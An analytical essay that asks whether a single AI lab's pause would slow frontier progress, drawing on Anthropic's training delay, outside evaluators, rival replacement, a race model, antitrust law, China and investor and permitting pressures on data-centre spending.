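The news was also partly old, because investors had known about a delay of more than a month since October. The listing is better evidence of what they thought of the delay. Buyers had the prospectus, including its warnings about lost revenue, and still paid more than the price range Anthropic first proposed. A delay of a month or so evidently did not stop a lab from selling shares in record amounts. Neither event is strong evidence of how investors would treat a year-long pause, which could cost Anthropic most of its revenue from new models.

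### Checking that a delay happened

Tech Trenches questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay took place. Outsiders didn't see the original November date and won't see training begin in January, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic's warnings tend to come close to a product launch or a share sale, although it admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

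The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to accept that a delay occurred, but a weaker reason to accept its stated length, because a company can choose an early planned date and then say it missed that date on purpose.

The 14-day rule is harder to check because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. For instance, a project to improve how reliably a model follows instructions could make it both safer and more useful.

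The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that outside observers cannot tell a data centre training a new model from one answering questions about recipes. It contrasts this with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty covered atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries could detect from far away, but left out underground tests, which they could not.

Amodei's answer is the outside evaluators in his September plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

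An evaluator with access to the company's plans and computing records could confirm a training delay by comparing the planned and actual start dates, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. To check the 14-day rule, the evaluator would need a log of every job that used the new model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches finds no commitment in his essay to have anyone check the 14 days or publish such a log.

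METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings a week later. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The records that would prove a delay, such as training plans and logs of computer use, are probably among those secrets.

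## Whether rivals replace what a slowing lab gives up

Rivals could take many of a slowing lab's customers within weeks, but they would have to wait years for most of its chips, which are under contract. The claim that rivals would replace what the lab gives up is therefore weaker for a short pause than for a long one.

Rivals' actions count as replacement only if they happen because a lab has slowed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, around the time Anthropic put off its next training run. Google would almost certainly have released them anyway, so they don't count as replacement, even though they gave Anthropic's customers alternatives.

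### Customers, staff, chips and funding

| What the lab gives up | How soon rivals could take it | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Days to months | Too little computing to serve them |
| Staff | Weeks to months | Unvested shares, or a preference for a careful employer |
| Chips | Months under cancellable contracts, years under the rest | Fixed leases and minimum payments |
| Funding | Weeks, for new money | Cash already raised stays with the lab |

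Customers can move to rivals fastest. OpenAI got the Department of War contract after Anthropic's dispute with the government, and other buyers may also switch. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation*). But new customers speed up a rival's research only after the rival has spent their money on chips and staff. A lab that stops training also has more chips for serving customers, so for a few months it might win some from its rivals.

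Researchers can change employers within weeks, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, but a lab that slows down can give them other work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capability research to safety and security during Anthropic's delay, so these engineers did not go to rivals.

Caution may also attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

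Chips are the hardest to replace quickly. Anthropic's five largest computing contracts would cost about $8.7 billion a month with everything running, and the SpaceX contract accounts for a little over a third of that. Anthropic can cancel that contract at short notice, and SpaceX trains its own models, so the capacity could go straight to a rival. Anthropic must pay for the rest into the 2030s, and rivals can use it only if Anthropic lets them. Replacement gets easier over several years, because a slowing lab would stop ordering new chips. With AI memory almost sold out until the end of 2028, another buyer would quickly take its place in the queue.

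A lab that slows down keeps the money it already has. New investment can go elsewhere, though OpenAI's difficulty filling its latest round suggests that investors don't automatically move their money to the next lab. Some promised money would end up with a rival. If Anthropic missed the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, Google could spend up to $30 billion on its own models instead.

### How much one lab's pause slows progress

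A simple model, invented here for illustration and not fitted to data, shows how much replacement matters. Suppose a lab holds a share *s* of all the chips and staff in frontier research and stops using them, and rivals take up a fraction *r* of what it drops. The input that remains is 1 − s(1 − r) of the old total. Progress probably falls by less than the input does, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, so the model raises this figure to a power *a*, called the elasticity:

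new pace ÷ old pace = (1 − s(1 − r))^a

With a = 0.5, halving the input slows progress by 29%. If a lab with a quarter of the input stops and rivals take up 80% of its share, total input falls by 5%, and progress continues at √0.95, or 97.5%, of its old pace.

| Who stops | s | r | Slowdown if a = 0.5 | Slowdown if a = 1 | Delay from a six-week stop, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, with heavy replacement | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 5% | 1 day |
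| One lab, with no replacement | 0.25 | 0 | 13% | 25% | 6 days |
| Labs with most of the input, together | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 72% | 20 days |

Even if rivals replace none of what a pausing lab gives up, its pause slows progress by only 13% when a = 0.5. The labs are right that pausing alone achieves little, but much of the reason is that each has only part of the total.

The model treats every unit of research as equal, so it may understate how much progress would slow if the leader stopped. If other labs copy the leader's methods, they will slow down too. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, in which case a pause might relieve some of the pressure on them.

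It also leaves out AI's contribution to research. According to Tech Trenches, METR thought that about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic probably came from the company's use of AI. If so, a slowdown now would leave researchers with weaker tools later, so its effect would grow over time.

Effects on norms and laws are missing as well. OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so. If a rival also copied a pause, *r* would be negative, because the rival would cut some of its own research instead of doing the research Anthropic gave up.

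### A race in which safety costs speed

The labs worry partly that less careful companies would take the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care developers take.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

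Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is better than losing by the safety level times *e*. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so the cut adds ε/n to the risk that it causes a disaster. The two effects balance when:

safety level = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, both choose complete safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

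| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. This complicates plans to slow AI together, because the checks that let labs trust each other could also show them how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

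The case in which everyone's capability is known is closest to today's situation, because labs publish test results. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. This supports Amodei's earlier point that a lab can use its lead to improve safety. But no one can measure μ or *e* for real labs, so the percentages are not forecasts.

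The model also has a single finish line, while real labs release a series of AI systems and can change their practices between releases. It does not directly support the replacement argument either. In the model, the danger usually falls when one team drops out, because the remaining teams have fewer rivals. That result assumes the remaining teams are no more reckless by nature than the team that left, which a safety-focused lab doubts.

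### How the reasoning entered Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's old promise to stop training was an if-then commitment, the term Karnofsky (2024) uses in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* for a company's advance statement of what it will do if a model becomes dangerous in some way. Karnofsky compared these commitments to the first rough version of a product, which the company should keep revising. It was therefore unsurprising that Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but its reason for dropping the promise was striking, since an executive pointed to what competitors were doing.

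In June, Anthropic published an essay on AI that builds its own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation the company wanted. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could check that they had. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one of those developers would never slow or pause.

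Anthropic made the same argument to investors in its October prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. But the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had already chosen to delay its next large training run. The company did so without waiting for anyone else, so in practice it accepts that a lab can slow down a little on its own.

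Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals replacing what a slowing lab gives up. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he wouldn't, the risk of replacement is not the main reason Anthropic keeps building.

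### An excuse that every lab can use

Felstead points out that each lab may think itself more careful than its competitors and so decide to keep going. They can't all be more careful than the others, but each may still be right that pausing alone would achieve little. Suppose four labs each hold 20% of research input and a = 0.5. If one lab pauses and rivals replace most of what it drops, progress slows by about 2%. If all four pause and the remaining labs replace a tenth of what they drop, progress slows by 47%.

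An appeal to conscience alone has failed before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because, according to Felstead, none could be confident the others would follow.

The excuse that rivals would replace whatever a slowing lab gives up is also convenient for companies with money at stake. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting the July petition, expresses concern that market competition and the need to justify their valuations are driving the two leading labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the race more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning it. Infobae complained in September that Amodei's plan made every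 real slowdown depend on other people.

A lab's sincerity is hard to judge when the course it argues for is also the profitable one. Its actions when its argument and its profits conflict are better evidence. Anthropic's delay, though only six weeks long, counts in its favour, as does its request for a law that would bind it along with everyone else.

### Proposals to slow down together

Anthropic endorsed the July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei signed it with his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

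The signatories did not ask labs to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. On that reading, pacing could succeed even if AI kept improving as fast as it does now.

Under Amodei's September plan, rivals could agree to limit the computing used in training, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In the essay setting out the plan, Amodei wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas current ones can.

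*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Endorsing a plan is easy, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators did not limit OpenAI's speed. On 30 November, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other labs to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement gives no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

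Amodei published his sequel on the same day. It proposes a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block dangerous ones.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would wait before using it to develop later ones, with likely exceptions for safety work.
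5. An agency would block models above set capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the proposed wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and the agency could extend it. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, and its last two releases were 48 days apart. At that rate, a company that waited 60 days could not use a new model to build the next one. A 90-day wait would also leave almost no time to use it on the one after that. Researchers could still use older models, so development would continue with weaker tools.

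The law is meant to keep rivals in the United States from replacing what a slowing lab gives up, since a lab could no longer gain by ignoring the rules. Amodei argues that one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo*. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing, but hasn't proposed values for the thresholds.

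*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that established labs could afford these rules while newcomers could not. Amodei replies that the rules would apply only to frontier companies. Whether they would depends on how much computation a model's training must use before the rules cover it. Hot Air, which is hostile to Amodei, cites a claim that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress set this threshold at 10^25 calculations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. If the claim is right, the draft would have covered companies well beyond the leading labs.

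Tech Trenches has the opposite complaint about a draft that Anthropic promoted in October. The draft would have let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The November essay asks for much stronger powers, so critics can reasonably ask which version Anthropic's lobbyists will support.

### Antitrust law

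Competitors in the United States may break the law if they agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts treat some kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

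Safety might not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry. A lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

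Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and other developers should pause work on similar models. The legal risk of such a pause depends on how the labs arrange it. The risk is small if each lab decides for itself, much larger if they sign a joint agreement, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. Felstead explains that the commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause hold are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

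Holland & Knight contrast an agreement among labs to slow capability development with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the two very differently, and the second carries less legal risk. Existing protections for joint research cover only part of what an agreement to slow development would need.

Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption and would prefer a narrow mechanism or a statute that required labs to stop at set thresholds, since labs that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Either would remove the antitrust obstacle, which does not depend on how much capital the labs or their backers have.

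### The China objection

A law that slowed only American labs would leave Chinese labs free to catch up. Hot Air reports that Chinese labs released the weights of new flagship models in nearly every month of 2026, and that one of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Chinese models that anyone can download cost as little as one-thirtieth of the price of their American rivals. Hot Air also says that probably no Chinese company would let in Western auditors.

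A narrow gap on one index doesn't show that Chinese labs could take the lead. Amodei says American labs are at most six to twelve months ahead in most cases, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That limits what a slowdown in America alone could achieve. If American labs halved their pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, the Chinese labs would catch up after 12 to 24 months. The frontier would then be six to twelve months behind where it would otherwise have been. With a gentler slowdown, the lead would last longer, but the total delay to the frontier would be the same. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants therefore mostly requires a bigger lead or slower progress in China.

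His main answer is export controls. He would combine the domestic rules with limits on selling advanced chips to China and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing, which would make it hard for Chinese labs to replace much of what American ones gave up. In the model above, labs outside the pause start with 20% of research input. They would have to expand by 40% to replace a tenth of what the others drop, and more than quadruple to replace 80%, in which case the joint slowdown would be only 8%.

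Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially when judged by whether Chinese labs would push far beyond the present frontier. Copying a leader's methods is easier than finding new ones, so Chinese labs might slow down as they caught up. Nobody has tested this, and testing it through an American slowdown would be risky.

China might also agree to slow down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about regulation at home than about international restraint, but doesn't rule out extraordinary efforts if political will changes. According to Hot Air, China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards AI that improves itself, so Beijing has some reason to share Amodei's worry.

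China's response to Amodei's September essay was still hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's support for export controls probably didn't help, because he is asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. Washington has not offered a slowdown either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

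## Whether investors or governments can slow the spending

By November 2026, many of the investors behind AI did not want speed, although the argument from capital assumes that they all do. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers that November, those who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. The bank's analysts said the "big message" was a call for a pause or slowdown in AI capital spending, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*.

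These managers were worried about returns rather than safety, and most would presumably welcome the same models at half the cost. Managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those holding fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. The survey measures opinion rather than voting power, since its 193 managers look after $526 billion, about 2% of what the nine large technology firms are worth.

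### The October sell-off

The big four lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results, more than the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. Business Standard dates the whole loss to Thursday 29 October, but the falls reported for that day don't add up to that much. Alphabet lost $499.8 billion that day, according to Financial Express' *$500 bn wiped out* (2026). Amazon fell by 4.25% before the market closed and by more afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *Google parent Alphabet’s shares plunge over 12%, wiping off $500 billion*. Microsoft fell by only 0.2%, and Meta had reported a week earlier, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

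The $900 billion probably covers about a week. Alphabet accounts for $500 billion and Amazon for almost $200 billion, including its after-hours fall. Meta's shares had dropped about 10% since its results, which adds roughly $180 billion and brings the total to $880 billion.

Alphabet's cash flow and search advertising were bigger surprises than new spending plans. The Korea Times' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the quarter, when analysts had expected $2.7 billion, and that its search advertising grew more slowly than they had forecast. Alphabet had also disclosed more than $1 trillion of commitments for infrastructure, energy and leases over several years, so shareholders could see that heavy spending would continue.

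Investors had objected to AI spending twice before in 2026, by selling technology shares in February and July. Anews' *Major US tech shares see over $1 trillion wiped off this week* (2026) describes the February sell-off, and The Business Times' *Magnificent 7 lose US$797 billion as AI sceptics dump tech stocks* (2026) describes the July one.

| Date | Companies | Loss in market value | What happened to spending plans |
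|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Six large technology firms | Over $1 trillion in a week | Rose from about $660 billion to $720–740 billion by autumn |
| 23 July | The "Magnificent Seven" (the big four, Apple, Nvidia and Tesla) | $797 billion in a day | Alphabet kept the higher forecast that had alarmed investors |
| Late October | The big four | Nearly $900 billion in about a week | Alphabet and Amazon unchanged, Meta's minimum higher, Microsoft's total $5 billion lower |

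The $660 billion may cover a slightly different list of companies, but Amazon raised its own spending plan from about $200 billion to $220 billion over the same months. Falling share prices did not hold the spending down in any of these cases.

### Whether any company cut back

None of the big four cut its 2026 spending plan in response to the October falls. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction came from late deliveries of capacity, and Alphabet still expects capital spending to rise "significantly" in 2027, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Although investors seemed to want less spending, Nebius raised its 2026 plan on 12 November from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion. Its shares fell nearly 12% in premarket trading, as CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026) reports.

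The large companies have looked for savings in staffing, which a company under pressure to save cash can cut long before it cuts chip orders. Microsoft offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 employees, according to Finance.ua. Amazon confirmed about 1,000 corporate job cuts in early December, the same week it sold $13 billion of convertible debt, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Shares Dip Nearly 2% as AI Sell-Off Spreads to Big Tech*.

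Customers want more computing than the companies can supply, which gives the companies a commercial reason to ignore their shareholders. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes CoreWeave's chief executive as saying the company is "largely sold out through 2027". CoreWeave's prices for older chips rose by 30–50% in one quarter, and Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. In a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut their AI budgets (PYMNTS, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). But the survey ran from May to July, before the falls that autumn. Some of the demand for computing also comes from labs that pay with investors' money, so it could shrink if investors lost patience.

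The large cloud companies may still cut their spending. In November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of them to announce a cut within six months, up from 30% in October. Shareholders at Amazon and Microsoft could vote for directors who want to spend less, but the founders of Meta and Alphabet could outvote their other shareholders.

Even some pessimists expect very large spending. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC that data-centre spending to 2030 might come to $3–4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. Spread over four years, her lower figure is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is at least what the big four are spending now.

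Investors have more influence over companies that need their money soon. OpenAI had lowered the target valuation for its latest round by 23 October, according to *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026). That was six days before Alphabet's record fall, although Meta's and Tesla's results had already unsettled the market. OpenAI was then still seeking about $30 billion. It later reduced the amount to at most $20 billion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

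If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, it will have $10 billion less than it wanted. The shortfall equals about three quarters of its operating loss in the third quarter, but only a little over 1% of the $856 billion it plans to spend on computing by the end of 2030. The smaller round is inconvenient but won't force OpenAI to slow down unless the next round goes worse.

Specialist cloud companies have suffered most. By 25 November the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 had reached almost 18%, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A company that borrowed $4 billion at that rate would pay $720 million a year in interest, compared with $240 million at 6%. CoreWeave can still borrow at lower rates against good security, and it planned a high-grade loan of at least $4 billion. The cost of insuring against default by Oracle,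 SpaceX and even Alphabet also reached a record. Alphabet can pay a little more for its debt without changing its plans, but CoreWeave may be unable to build at all if its lenders stay this nervous.

### The fall after the midterm elections

In the American midterm elections, the Democrats won heavily and voters backed limits on data centres. Two days later, on 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the loss at roughly $2.3 trillion.

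Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, linked the Nasdaq's fall to the Democrats' gains in races for governor. He expected slower data-centre construction to be the election's lasting theme, according to The Jakarta Post's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as Democrats win prompts AI fears* (2026). The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

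Share price movements fit this explanation. On Wednesday, the day after the vote, the Dow Jones index of large American companies rose by 3% while data-centre shares fell, so investors were not worried about the result in general. On Thursday AMD lost 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta lost only 2–4% each. A limit on new data centres would hurt the companies that sell equipment for them, but it would do less harm to companies that already own many, because existing computing would become scarcer and more expensive to rent.

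But worries about debt would produce much the same ranking, since the big four also have the most cash. Interest rates had risen since late summer, CoreWeave and Nebius had both lost half or more of their value since 6 October, and chip shares had climbed a long way before they fell. The timing also counts slightly against the political explanation, because the election result was largely known on Wednesday and the biggest fall came on Thursday. However, Thursday's economic news was good and the yield on ten-year government bonds went down, so neither explains the fall in shares. Fear of limits probably caused much of it, with worries about financing making shareholders quicker to sell.

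If investors expected effective limits on data centres to cut Nvidia's value by 30%, a 9.3% fall in its shares would mean they raised their estimate of the chance of such limits by roughly 31 percentage points. If they expected a 60% cut, the increase would be about 16 points. Both figures assume that nothing else moved the shares.

Investors sold shares when they thought governors and local officials might interfere, so they appear to believe that governments can delay data centres. This counts against the premise that whoever has the most capital sets the pace, because these investors own the capital. The sales are weaker evidence that governments can slow progress in AI capability, since companies could build abroad or use more of their existing chips for training. Share prices would also fall if the limits made data centres more expensive without delaying them.

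### Whether a financial bust would slow AI

A crash could slow the spending without any official or board deciding to slow it. Spending would not fall immediately, because companies have already ordered the next year or two of equipment. Nebius says that advance payments from customers, together with loans secured on existing contracts, will cover 75–85% of its 2027 spending. A crash in early 2027 would therefore mainly reduce the computing capacity that arrives in 2028 and later, provided the customers could still pay.

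Labs that depend on outside money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to reduce spending first. Training is an obvious place to cut, because a training run costs money for months before the new model earns any, while a chip that serves customers brings in revenue immediately.

In an invented example, the industry has 100 units of computing and adds 60 a year. After two years it has 220. If a crash halves the additions, it has 160, or 27% less. Under the model used earlier for a single lab's pause, with the elasticity at 0.5, progress would be about 15% slower by the end of the second year. The model ignores old chips that wear out and assumes research gets the same share of computing as before.

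There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. Alphabet has large cash reserves and its own frontier lab, and Microsoft still pays for its data centres from its operations. If bankrupt cloud companies had to sell their equipment, chips would become cheaper, and a surviving lab whose computing costs halved could do twice as much training for the same money. Something similar happened after the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Many of the telecoms companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and later internet companies used the cable cheaply, though AI chips would not last as long.

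Governments might also step in with money. The American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Abu Dhabi's MGX invests in American labs, and China subsidises its chip industry. But it is not certain that a government would rescue a lab. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout and that other companies would replace any that failed.

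A severe bust would probably slow progress for a few years without stopping it. It would also change who leads. Google DeepMind would be in a strong position. Anthropic, with about $250 billion in cash, should outlast OpenAI, but either lab might end up owned by one of its suppliers. People who want slower AI for safety's sake could get the delay and still dislike the result, because the companies with the most cash are not necessarily the most careful.

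### Why governments may hesitate

Politicians have reasons to protect the boom even if they dislike data centres. The big four plan to spend about $320 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. That increase equals 1% of the American economy, so it would add about a percentage point to the year's growth, before adjusting for inflation, if it all went to American suppliers. The actual contribution is smaller because the companies import much of their equipment.

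Spending contributes directly to growth only when it increases. If the big four spent another $730 billion in 2027, data-centre construction would continue at a record pace but add nothing directly to growth. A government could therefore see the economy slow down even if it hadn't stopped any construction. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only 4% of the economy. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have encouraged other investment.

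Savers are exposed to AI companies through the stock market. JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related shares had produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Pension funds own many of these shares through index funds. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, so a pension fund with $100 billion in an S&P 500 index fund would have lost $4.4 billion that day.

The losses could spread well beyond shareholders. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would wipe out $20 trillion of American household wealth, about 70% of the country's yearly output, and cost foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Households would then spend less, so companies with no connection to AI would lose sales. The IMF also fears a "triple whammy" in which losses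 in one part of the AI industry would reach the others.

These figures give governments more reason to avoid a crash than to avoid a gradual slowdown. Only 3% of the fund managers in the November survey expected a recession, although more than half expected a large cloud company to cut its AI spending. If they are right, governments can let spending level off without a recession. Waiting is also risky, because every further year of borrowing would make a later crash more damaging. But many politicians have enough reason to leave the boom alone, since its benefits come before the next election and the damage may come later.

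### Permits and electricity

Officials can slow AI without matching big technology companies' spending. A data centre needs land, a building permit and a lot of electricity, and in most places a local council, a regulator or a grid operator can refuse one of them. The chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, names power, permits and skilled labour as limits on how fast spending turns into working computers. When permits are the main limit, spending more money doesn't add computing capacity.

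Local opposition was already affecting construction before the midterms. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, found that by March 2025 opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. Some developers presumably moved their projects to counties with less opposition, so the national total fell by less than these figures suggest.

When a government restricts data centres, developers may build them in another country instead. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Growth on the island slowed, but much of the construction moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia.

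A limit in a large American state would be harder to avoid. By late 2025, large users, mostly data centres, had asked the main grid operator in Texas for more than 200 gigawatts of connections. The operator's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so they will never build most of these. A 2025 Texas law makes large new users disclose duplicate applications, pay for the grid studies and reduce their demand in an emergency. These rules remove speculative projects from the queue and protect households from blackouts. They don't cap the number of data centres, and a shorter queue may help serious developers connect sooner.

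Companies can also avoid the grid by generating their own power. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before it had permits for them, and in July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines. A permit rule slows a company only if officials enforce it. Also in July 2025, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres.

Governments can therefore do much to slow data centre construction by refusing permits, but this would take longer to affect AI models. Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management points out that officials have already approved many data centres, while many others still need permits. Refusing those permits would have little effect on the models that labs train in 2027.

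### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip supply is easier to control than construction because fewer companies are involved. TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024, few enough for a government to track each one. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need.

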